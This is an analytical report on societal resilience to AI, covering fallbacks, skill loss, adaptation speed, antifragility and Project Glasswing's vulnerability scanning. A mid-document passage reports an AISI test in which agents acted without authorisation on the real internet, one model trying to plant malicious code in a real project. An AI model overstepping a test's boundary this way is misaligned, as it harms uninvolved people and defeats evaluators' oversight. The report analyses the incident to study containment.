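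Releasing an update in stages limits how many computers a faulty one reaches. If CrowdStrike had first sent its 2024 update to 1% of the computers that later crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This works for faults that appear quickly, but if an update makes a model slightly worse at spotting leaks, the supplier may have sent it to everyone before anybody notices.

A manual fallback lets people do the essential work themselves, and rehearsing it shows whether they can. In October 2021 a maintenance error cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. The outage disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix it. The company's practice at recovering from large failures helped it restart services safely, but it had never rehearsed losing the whole network that connects its data centres.

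### How long is too long?

British financial regulators already require firms to plan on the assumption that systems will fail. A firm must identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance (the maximum tolerable disruption) for each, and show that it can stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that these rules already cover AI, but that many firms assess their models only for qualities such as fairness, accuracy and documentation. A bank whose model does well on these measures could still be unable to serve customers when the model's supplier goes offline.

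Shelby proposes sorting each use of AI by how important it is and how easily the firm could replace it. The most dangerous uses are important ones with no fallback. For example, a bank creates such a use if it replaces its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with a model and then scraps the rules. A bank that uses a chatbot but keeps a staffed call centre is safer, until it cuts the call centre's staff to save money. On this view, a fallback on paper does not count if it has no staff or budget.

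A limit measured in hours of downtime also misses what Shelby calls silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time but is wrong more often. Suppose the benefits office's software decides 1,000 claims a day and its error rate rises from 8% to 12%. If nobody notices for 90 days, the software gets 3,600 more claims wrong. A three-day outage would delay at most 3,000 claims, and everyone would know about it. Shelby therefore wants firms to set a limit on errors too, and to check models regularly against cases with known answers.

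Shelby illustrates the method with three stylised examples but does not test it on a real firm. The method is also harder to apply when a firm rents a model and cannot inspect its workings.

Limits on disruption would make sense outside finance. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, recommended in 2024 that critical services have "minimum viable delivery objectives". *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls for resilience measures before AI becomes too deeply embedded in US critical infrastructure to change at a reasonable cost. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

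The Carnegie study also describes a loop in which utilities increasingly depend on AI, while AI depends on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in. The timing argument is persuasive, since keeping manual controls costs a utility less than reinstalling them. But acting early means choosing measures before anyone knows which work best, which is a reason to start with cheap ones such as drills.

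### Three days without the model

Consider an invented water utility that supplies 80,000 people from four pumping stations. It rents an AI model that forecasts demand, sets the pumps and chlorine doses, looks for leaks and answers customers. At nine on a Monday morning the provider goes offline for three days. The utility has set these limits:

| Service | Longest tolerable disruption | Fallback |
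|---|---|---|
| Water pressure | None | Automatic level switches and operators |
| Chlorine dosing | One hour | Fixed dose, with water tests by hand |
| Finding leaks | One day | Patrols and customers' calls |
| Billing | Two weeks | None needed |

According to SecurityBuzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology*, an industrial AI system that faults should fall back to a safe state, such as manual control or a frozen setting. A frozen setting may be safe only for a limited time, however. Suppose an AI system that controls water pumps faults and leaves them at their last setting, 1,000 cubic metres an hour. If customers use 1,200 cubic metres an hour on a hot day and the tanks hold 6,000, the tanks will be empty after 30 hours unless somebody takes over.

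Running a station by hand requires one operator on duty around the clock. For four stations, that is 12 eight-hour shifts a day, or 36 over the three days. The utility has eight trained operators who can each work one shift a day, so it can cover only 24. Two stations have simple switches that start the pumps when a tank is low and stop them when it is full. These use more electricity than the AI system did, but they need no operator, so the utility has to fill only 18 shifts.

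The utility has enough operators on paper, but only five of the eight have run a station by hand in the past year, and those five can cover just 15 shifts. The neighbouring utility might lend some operators, unless it uses the same AI provider and needs them too. A contract with a second provider might also help, though its model could share some of the first one's faults.

When the service returns on Thursday, the model is missing three days of data. The staff should let it make recommendations but not control anything until they have compared its figures with their own. Meanwhile, they can deal with the bills, since the delay has done little harm.

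### Keeping people in practice

The best recent measurement of skill loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish centres where experienced doctors had begun using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the patients examined without AI may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that experts might lose some of their skill within months.

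*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post, argues by analogy with aviation and medicine that operators may keep their override buttons but stop practising manual control. Nobody seems to have measured this in water or power plants. The post also notes that public documents rarely record how much daily operation depends on AI, so an outsider could not tell whether this was happening.

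A profession can also lose its skills by failing to recruit. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many US states still relied on to pay unemployment benefits. Few students learned it, because people had considered it obsolete for decades. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep payments going.

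Price fears that AI could cause similar shortages in other essential occupations even if it never fully replaces them. Students avoid careers that they expect to disappear, and employers stop training people they expect not to need. He proposes a reserve of critical workers, supported by programmes to train them and preserve their skills. The COBOL case shows that such shortages can happen, but the rescue worked because enough retired programmers were still alive and willing to help.

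The water utility's eight operators could each practice by running a station by hand for one shift a month. That would take 96 shifts a year, only about 5% of their working time. They would also find out whether the old control panels still worked.

### When failure is affordable

Safe-to-fail design is reasonable only if failures are bounded, visible and reversible. Failures must stay within limits set in advance, people must notice them early enough to respond, and it must be possible to restore what was lost or at least compensate those harmed. Jones and colleagues recognised these limits in 1975, writing that nobody could build a trial nuclear plant to learn from its failure, and that knowing where a threshold lies is of little use after an irreversible collapse.

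Many uses of AI meet the conditions for safe-to-fail design. A company that offers a model through its own servers can monitor how people use it and withdraw it the same day. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot recall downloaded copies, so it needs to do its dangerous experiments before release. A hospital can try an AI scheduling tool in one clinic, but it should not find the safe limit for a drug dose by trial and error, because an error could kill a patient.

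The boundary of a trial can also fail. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project (AISI, 2026), but no harm resulted.

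The trial was meant to reveal dangerous behaviour, and it did. But the failure was not bounded, because it reached people who had never agreed to take part. It was also not visible soon enough. Staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had already been "sustained". A smaller trial might have been falsely reassuring. At a rate of 10 in 122, ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of showing nothing wrong.

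AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how staff design them. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Researchers can let models fail inside the test environment and learn from the failures, but the environment's boundary has to be fail-safe. Tighter limits on internet access may also make the tests less realistic, since AISI had given the agents that access to match a real attacker's.

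## Adaptive capacity and the speed of change

AISI drew on its adaptive capacity when it changed how it runs cyber tests after the July 2026 incident. To adapt in this way, people have to detect a change and learn what it means. They also need slack (spare time, money or staff) to respond and the authority to alter the rules.

If one of these is missing, the others may achieve little. Clerks at the benefits office may notice within a week that the software misreads a new kind of pension letter, and they may know how to fix the problem. But if only a ministry can change the procedure, the clerks will keep sending out wrong decisions.

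### Moving the ball or reshaping the valley

In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (2004), Walker, Holling and colleagues define adaptability as the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience. In Holling's picture of the ball and the valleys, these people can move the ball away from the ridge, make it harder to push, or move the ridge itself. They can also act on larger and smaller systems that affect the valley's shape.

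Suppose phosphorus washed from farms has turned a lake murky. Managers can add a chemical that locks up the phosphorus already in the water. This may return the lake to its clear state, but run-off from the same fields can turn it murky again. If the farmers reduce the phosphorus in their soils, the murky state's stability domain shrinks and the clear state's grows. That takes longer and requires the agreement of people who do not manage the lake. Walker and colleagues write that adaptive management, in which managers treat policies as experiments and revise them, has often failed because the governance structures around it prevented it from working.

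Walker and colleagues call the capacity for transformation "transformability". One of their examples is southeastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had left the land worse for livestock and the terms of trade had declined. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, ranchers removed their cattle and fences and merged many ranches into a few wildlife conservancies, which they ran jointly for tourism and hunting. Walker and colleagues also list Zimbabwe among the places where an autocratic regime later set such changes back, so a community may be able to transform itself only if higher authorities allow it.

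### A cycle that almost any history fits

Walker and colleagues place these abilities within an adaptive cycle of four phases. In a forest's growth phase, fast-growing plants take over open ground. During conservation, trees lock up a growing share of the light and nutrients, and the forest becomes less flexible. A fire or an insect outbreak frees these resources in the release phase, and new seedlings compete for them during reorganisation. The next forest may resemble the old one or differ greatly from it. New Brunswick's forestry industry arguably went through something similar when a coming shortage of wood led to a new licensing law.

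The cycle is hard to test. Its four phases allow 12 moves between them. The standard order uses four of these, and Walker and colleagues allow three more: from conservation back to growth, from growth straight to release, and from reorganisation back to release. A system that made any of these seven moves would be consistent with the theory. They also write that collapse "inevitably" follows conservation, but they don't say when, so no period of stability would be evidence against the claim. They call the cycle a metaphor. A researcher could test a stricter version by stating in advance how to measure each phase and how long it should last.

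The cycle suggests that people can change rules most easily just after a failure. This is plausible, but it is a claim about politics, so evidence from forests cannot establish it.

### Stretching when surprised

Resilience engineers study how people keep hospitals, space missions and computer networks running when plans fail. In 2015 David Woods, one of the field's founders, sorted the uses of "resilience" into four groups. Two were familiar ones, rebound after a shock and robustness. The others were "graceful extensibility", which is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise takes it past its limits, and ways of organising a system so that it can keep adapting as conditions change.

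Woods, in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, contrasts stretching with brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance at the limit. The danger sign is saturation, when current problems leave people no room for manoeuvre to deal with the next one. Richard Cook, a physician whose research Woods cites, studied how intensive care staff avoid this. They keep track of which patients are "bumpable", or well enough to move elsewhere if somebody sicker arrives, a reserve that the hospital's bed count would not show.

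Simple arithmetic shows how saturation can spread. Suppose six patients an hour arrive at an emergency department with 20 beds, and each stays three hours. On average they occupy 6 × 3, or 18 beds. Two of every six then need a ward bed. If the wards are short of nurses and take these patients an hour later than usual, the patients fill another two emergency beds, leaving none free for a bus crash. If the delay is two hours, the department needs 22 beds and patients wait in the corridor. The ward staff have protected their own patients at the expense of the hospital, behaviour that Woods calls "locally adaptive, but globally maladaptive".

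Adaptation also fails when people respond too slowly to keep up with events or keep using an approach that no longer works. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) argues that managers often cause these failures. After a surprise, they blame staff for departing from the plan and demand stricter compliance. But plans never cover everything, and the staff had been quietly filling the gaps. Fear of punishment then discourages the initiative that the next surprise will require. Woods accepts that initiative can go too far, and that people who improvise without coordination get in one another's way.

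The evidence is mainly case studies. *Resilient health care performance in the real world* compares eight. In one, a Vancouver emergency department had to respond immediately to a riot by hockey fans in 2011, while in Japanese and Belgian cases staff adjusted step by step. All eight are examples of resilient performance, so they cannot show how often improvisation fails. Saturation is easier to test, because a hospital can record its free beds and nurses each hour and check whether care gets worse as they run out.

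### Three steps toward keeping control

Bernardi and colleagues describe society's adaptation to AI as a repeating cycle of three steps. People first identify and assess the risks. They then identify and assess possible responses, considering avoidance, defence and remedy. Finally, they carry out the best responses and measure whether they work, and the results feed into the next round.

One of their examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Each institution hands over decisions because AI seems more efficient, until AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and people can no longer oversee them effectively.

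The benefits office could be an early case. Its managers could assess the risk by looking at the developer's test results, counting how often clerks overrule the software, and collecting reports of harm. Regulators could practise avoidance by barring the software from refusing claims until it has passed trials, as new medicines must before they are approved. For defence, they could require a clerk's approval, audit decisions before they take effect, and protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, the office could withdraw a harmful system and tell other offices about the fault.

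The last step of the cycle matters because a measure can be adopted and still do little. Suppose a new law requires a clerk to approve every decision. The software decides 1,000 claims a day, but the clerks can properly assess only 200. If they sign all 1,000, each claim gets a fifth of the attention it needs. The managers could test the clerks' review by adding claims with known errors and counting how many the clerks catch. If the clerks miss most of them, the office could hire more people or require approval only for refusals.

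Societies have completed this cycle before, but slowly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay on the same framework, gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of vehicles but began to fall around 1970, even as that number kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. Seat belts remained effective from one decade to the next, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may be permanent. For instance, if job losses made a society unstable, helping workers would become harder.

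### A hundredfold in two years

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. Over T months, a horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of

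2^(T/d)

A two-year rule-making cycle therefore spans nearly seven doublings, or a hundredfold increase. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, they would reach 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by the time a rule begun today took effect.

The European Union has taken much longer than two years. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*, the European Commission proposed the law in 2021 and the EU published it in July 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI, which includes software for deciding who receives public benefits, were to start in August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shorter delay is 16 months, during which time horizons would grow 22-fold at METR's rate.

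One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first in October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. Still, enforcing the duties before companies knew how to meet them might have increased paperwork more than safety.

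Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A claimant's right to have a person review a refusal remains useful however capable the software becomes, while a list of dangerous models may be out of date on the day it takes effect. The EU can move faster when it doesn't need technical standards. The same amendment added new prohibitions, including one on apps that make fake nude images, and these applied from 2 December 2026.

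### What the hundredfold leaves out

The growth rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even so, a 10% error in either direction would compound over two years, putting the total increase anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold.

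The meaning of a hundredfold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Performance on tasks that a computer can mark is also weak evidence of judgement. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

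Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI at work inside the companies. For tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark's estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would lag the benchmark by only five doublings, or 18 months, which is not much time for a regulator. But Naam finds the gap is growing, which would mean useful ability is improving more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

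Change inside AI companies has been fast. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports later OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, perhaps by a factor of two, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

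### Slow offices and quick criminals

A new capability affects society only once people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them. On this view, the two-year rule has to keep pace with how fast hospitals and ministries reorganise, which is far slower than a doubling every 3.6 months.

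Some evidence supports this. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results. These figures come from an article about an investor's views, and "results" could mean many things.

The reply works best for harms that come from institutions' own use of AI. A ministry that takes five years to automate its decisions gives its critics five years to object. But criminals can adopt AI without going through institutional procurement, and the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise markedly within about two months in the autumn of 2026. The slowness that delays a hospital's use of AI also delays its defences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human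 and organisational change to set the pace, but they call for serious institutional reform and argue that resilience "must become central".

A regulator therefore needs to know how fast the harm is growing, which may differ greatly from how fast the models are improving. Suppose a new kind of fraud costs a country $1 million a month at first, and losses double every d months until a rule stops it after T months. The total loss in millions of dollars is

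(d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

| Losses double every | Rule after 6 months | Rule after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | $11 million | $522 million |
| 12 months | $7 million | $52 million |
| 36 months | $6 million | $31 million |

Real frauds eventually run out of victims, so the largest figure is probably too high. But the table shows why the two sides can disagree so strongly about the same two-year delay. The delay adds a moderate amount of harm if harm spreads at the speed of office reform, but if it keeps pace with the benchmark, nearly all the damage happens while officials are still drafting.

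### Adaptation that backfires, and its limits

Climate researchers call a measure "maladaptation" when it ends up increasing people's vulnerability or shifting it onto others, as a levee does when it attracts building on a flood plain. Trying to keep up with AI can have the same effect. Bernardi and colleagues note that institutions may come to rely on AI auditors as AI systems produce work that people find harder to supervise. The benefits office could clear its backlog of checks this way, but the auditor may make the same mistakes as the first model, and the clerks would lose the practice they need to notice them.

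The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, also distinguishes soft limits to adaptation from hard ones. At a soft limit, people have no workable option now but could gain one with more money, more knowledge or better institutions. A farmer who cannot afford irrigation has reached a soft limit. At a hard limit, no adaptation can prevent intolerable harm, as when the sea becomes too warm for a coral reef to survive.

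Delays in technical standards are a soft limit, since more staff and money could shorten them. Recalling published model weights faces a hard limit, because nobody can retrieve every copy, but people can still defend against what the copies make possible. Time can turn a soft limit into a hard one. A hospital may be able to replace its vulnerable computers in three years, but this will not help a patient who dies during an attack in the second year.

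Governments can shorten some delays by granting authority before they need it. A financial regulator could let banks hold suspicious kinds of payment for 90 days while it studies a new fraud. In the fraud example, a temporary hold that worked as well as the full rule but came after six months instead of 24 would save $25 million in the slowest case and $511 million in the fastest, provided the regulator could renew it until the rule was ready. Each renewal should require fresh evidence that the hold still stops fraud, because it also delays honest payments.

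## Antifragility and whether societies can gain from stress

A regulator that studies a new fraud and writes a better rule has adapted, but the victims would still have been better off without the fraud. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues that some things do better with shocks than without them. In *Antifragility*, Taleb (2011) coined the word to describe the contents of an imaginary parcel stamped "please mishandle", which on average benefit from rough treatment. His 2012 book *Antifragile* applies the term to things that "thrive and grow when exposed to volatility, randomness, disorder, and stressors" (quoted in Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications*).

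### Gaining from swings

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, connect the idea to the shape of a curve. Let f(x) be a system's response to a dose x of stress. If f is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, then a varying dose gives a better average response than a steady dose of the same average size:

average of f(x) ≥ f(average of x)

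If f is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, the inequality reverses. Compare a steady dose of 5 with a dose that alternates between 0 and 10:

| Response | Steady dose of 5 | Alternating 0 and 10, on average |
|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | 25 | 50 |
| 5x (straight) | 25 | 25 |
| −x² (concave) | −25 | −50 |

The middle row shows that a system can benefit from stress without benefiting from variability. A system with the response 5x does better with every extra unit of stress, but it gains nothing from variability in stress.

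Antifragility requires more than convexity. Taleb and Douady define a payoff as antifragile over a stated range if more variability increases its gains there at least proportionally, while its sensitivity on the losing side stays below a set limit. A $1 million investment in a risky company may meet both conditions, because the investor can lose no more than $1 million and might make $50 million.

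Taleb and Douady also propose a simple test for fragility. Suppose a government expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If the two are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, although expected unemployment is still 9%. A bank that tests itself against a 15% fall in the stock market should likewise repeat the calculation at 10% and 20%. If its losses increase much more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, the bank is fragile. They cite Dexia, a bank that got into financial trouble soon after passing an official stress test.

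### Why the curve has to bend back

Hormesis is a pattern in which a small dose of something helps an organism but a large dose harms it. For example, lifting a moderate weight strengthens a muscle, while lifting a much heavier one can tear it. Toxicologists disagree about how common the pattern is with poisons and radiation.

An invented response shows how hormesis can combine with convexity:

f(x) = x²(12 − x)/4

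The benefit peaks at 64 at a dose of 8, falls to zero at 12 and then turns into harm, reaching −98 at 14. For doses below 4 the curve is convex, so the system gains from variation. Alternating between 0 and 4 gives an average benefit of 16, compared with 10 from a steady 2. Above 4 the curve is concave, and variation reduces the benefit. Alternating between 4 and 12 averages 16, whereas a steady 8 gives 64.

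No real response can stay convex at every dose, because nothing in nature can improve without limit. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022), which applies the mathematics to cancer treatment, therefore defines antifragility as a local property. This makes it awkward to rank whole systems, since a bank, for example, could be antifragile to small frauds and fragile to a run on deposits. *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems* (2024) does rank whole systems, on a spectrum from fragility through adaptiveness, resilience and robustness to antifragility.

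### Is it more than adaptive capacity?

Suppose criminals attack the computers of a hospital that normally treats 100 patients a day. If the hospital is robust, it keeps treating 100. If it is resilient in the engineering sense, it might drop to 60 and climb steadily back to 100 over ten days, treating 200 fewer patients than usual in that time. If the staff also learn something from the attack, such as a quicker way to admit patients, they might end up treating 105 a day.

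This hospital has learned, but it has gained on balance only if the quicker method stays useful for at least 40 days, the time needed for five extra patients a day to make up for the 200. The staff might also have discovered the method in a drill, without an attack. Antifragility does not require learning either. Taleb and Douady count natural selection as antifragile because a more variable environment helps robust species survive and eliminates those whose advantage depends on particular conditions.

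One objection to antifragility is that it adds little to existing concepts. Taleb contrasts it with resilience that only returns a system to its old state, but ecologists and disaster planners had long defined resilience more broadly, and the concept of adaptive capacity already covers learning from shocks.

Aven (2015), in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*, replies that the concept makes an important contribution to risk analysis. It draws attention to how performance changes over time, and to the need for some variation, uncertainty and risk now to achieve high performance later. An analyst who only tries to reduce today's risk could overlook this. This is a useful corrective, though Holling had made much the same case about ecosystems. Taleb's claim about convexity, that the same total stress can do more good if it arrives unevenly, is more distinctive. Adaptive capacity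 does not imply this, and people who call a society antifragile rarely test it.

### Four premises and two industries

Optimists argue that today's AI-related frauds, errors and break-ins will leave society better prepared for worse ones. This argument holds only if each shock is small enough to survive, there is time to recover before the next, the lessons reach people who were not hit, and the survival of those who come out stronger does not depend on others being ruined.

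Airline safety meets these conditions unusually well. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight at one in 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977 and one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. A crash can kill everyone aboard, but it does not cause other aircraft to crash. Investigators publish the causes, and regulators can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type.

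The lessons did not always spread. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same high ground on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US government then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots from any airline could report near misses with some protection from penalties. A second accident can also happen before the cause of the first is fixed. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down. Boeing was still working on a fix when the second one crashed.

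Aviation is strong evidence that an industry can learn from failure, but weaker evidence for antifragility. Nobody thinks flying would be safer with more crashes, and the industry can learn many of the same lessons from near-miss reports, without any deaths.

Banking has a more mixed record. One bank's failure can bring down others, because banks lend to one another and frightened depositors may withdraw their money from other banks too. Some crises led to lasting improvements. After thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, Congress created deposit insurance, which gave small savers much less reason to join a run. After 2008, international rules raised banks' minimum core capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer.

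But the lessons of one crisis may not fit the next. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates caused losses on bonds that were safe from default. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The authorities protected even deposits above the insurance limit, which may make large depositors less careful in future. Banking also fails the fourth premise when a rescued bank emerges stronger while other people bear the losses. Taleb's "chief ethical rule" in *Antifragile* forbids gaining from disorder at the expense of other people's fragility. For example, a security company may be antifragile if its sales rise with every wave of attacks, even though its customers are not.

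### What survivors cannot show

Taleb and Douady point out that the earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. Any building that such tremors seriously harmed would have fallen long ago, so the buildings still standing must be nearly immune to them. This does not show that the tremors strengthened the buildings or that the buildings would survive a large earthquake.

Survivors can also look stronger as a group even when none of them has improved. Suppose 500 firms each have a 90% chance of stopping a serious attack and another 500 have a 50% chance. Every firm faces one attack, and those that fail to stop it close. On average, 450 firms from the first group and 250 from the second survive, and the other 300 close. The average chance of stopping an attack is about 76% among the survivors, up from 70% among the original firms, although no firm has changed its defences.

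Economists might still count this as progress if better firms take over the lost business. But it is a poor model for a society, because a town may have no replacement for its only hospital if it closes. Researchers can separate improvement from selection only by following the same organisations over time, including those that closed.

### Project Glasswing

Software security is the most likely place to find a real gain from AI-related stress, because one repair can protect millions of computers. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking ability, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The first members included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model looks for weaknesses an attacker would use, but the defenders decide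 when and where it looks.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the public count of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November:

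| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to 4,458. Not all of these are flaws awaiting a patch. Some reports are duplicates or false alarms, some describe flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches.

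VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. It also reports that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That evidence is ambiguous, since flaws that defenders repair in time should also go unexploited. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the figures and found that the 217 came from a narrower category in Anthropic's records than the 629 patches. He adds that outsiders cannot see what partners repair privately in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. But he agrees that much of the burden falls on maintainers.

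For those maintainers, the volume of reports is the stress, and the first two premises look doubtful. A volunteer who can handle 20 reports a month can recover from a month of 40 if none arrive the next month. If 40 arrive every month, the backlog reaches 240 in a year. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Companies with paid staff cope better. In three weeks, business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own code with a publicly available Claude model. Górny (2026) warns in *The next circle of security hell* that the rush to patch may be making some software worse, as volunteers take on more than one person can manage.

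InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents also leave developers less time to release a repair, because they can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A released patch protects only those who install it. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC found even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which a patch already existed.

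It is harder to judge whether those who gain do so at others' expense. The selected partners got the model's help first, which left everyone else relatively easier to attack, but repairs to shared software help outsiders too. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August it began using a stronger model to scan business customers' code, without giving them the model itself, and committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

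### Did the model help, or the money?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, serious flaws recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

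Curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, was the hardest test. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI still thinks it may save defenders time, because it generally raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Anthropic's open-source scanner later sent reports to curl. VulnCheck says curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

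People who use the repaired software benefit whether the model or the money made the difference. But knowing which it was helps predict what will happen when attackers have similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such models within six to 12 months. The clearest advance is in a skill that attackers need, while the human work of checking and repairing holds defenders back. The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they can watch and change their own systems, but warns that this is "not a given".

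### What a net gain would look like

Falling losses per attack would be promising, but misleading if attacks become cheaper. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks in one year and 100 succeed, each costing the victim $100,000. The total loss is $10 million, or $10,000 per attack. The next year AI helps them launch 10,000 attacks, of which 200 succeed, each causing the same loss as before. The loss per attack falls to $2,000, but the total doubles to $20 million. The defences may not have improved, since many of the extra attacks could have been clumsy.

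For a better measure, analysts would run test attacks of a fixed standard on the same group of organisations each year, and record how many succeed and how much damage they could do. They would also need total losses from real attacks, the cost of repairs, including volunteers' time, and the time from a flaw's discovery until most users have installed the patch. There would be a net gain if losses and defence costs together were lower than they would have been without the stress.

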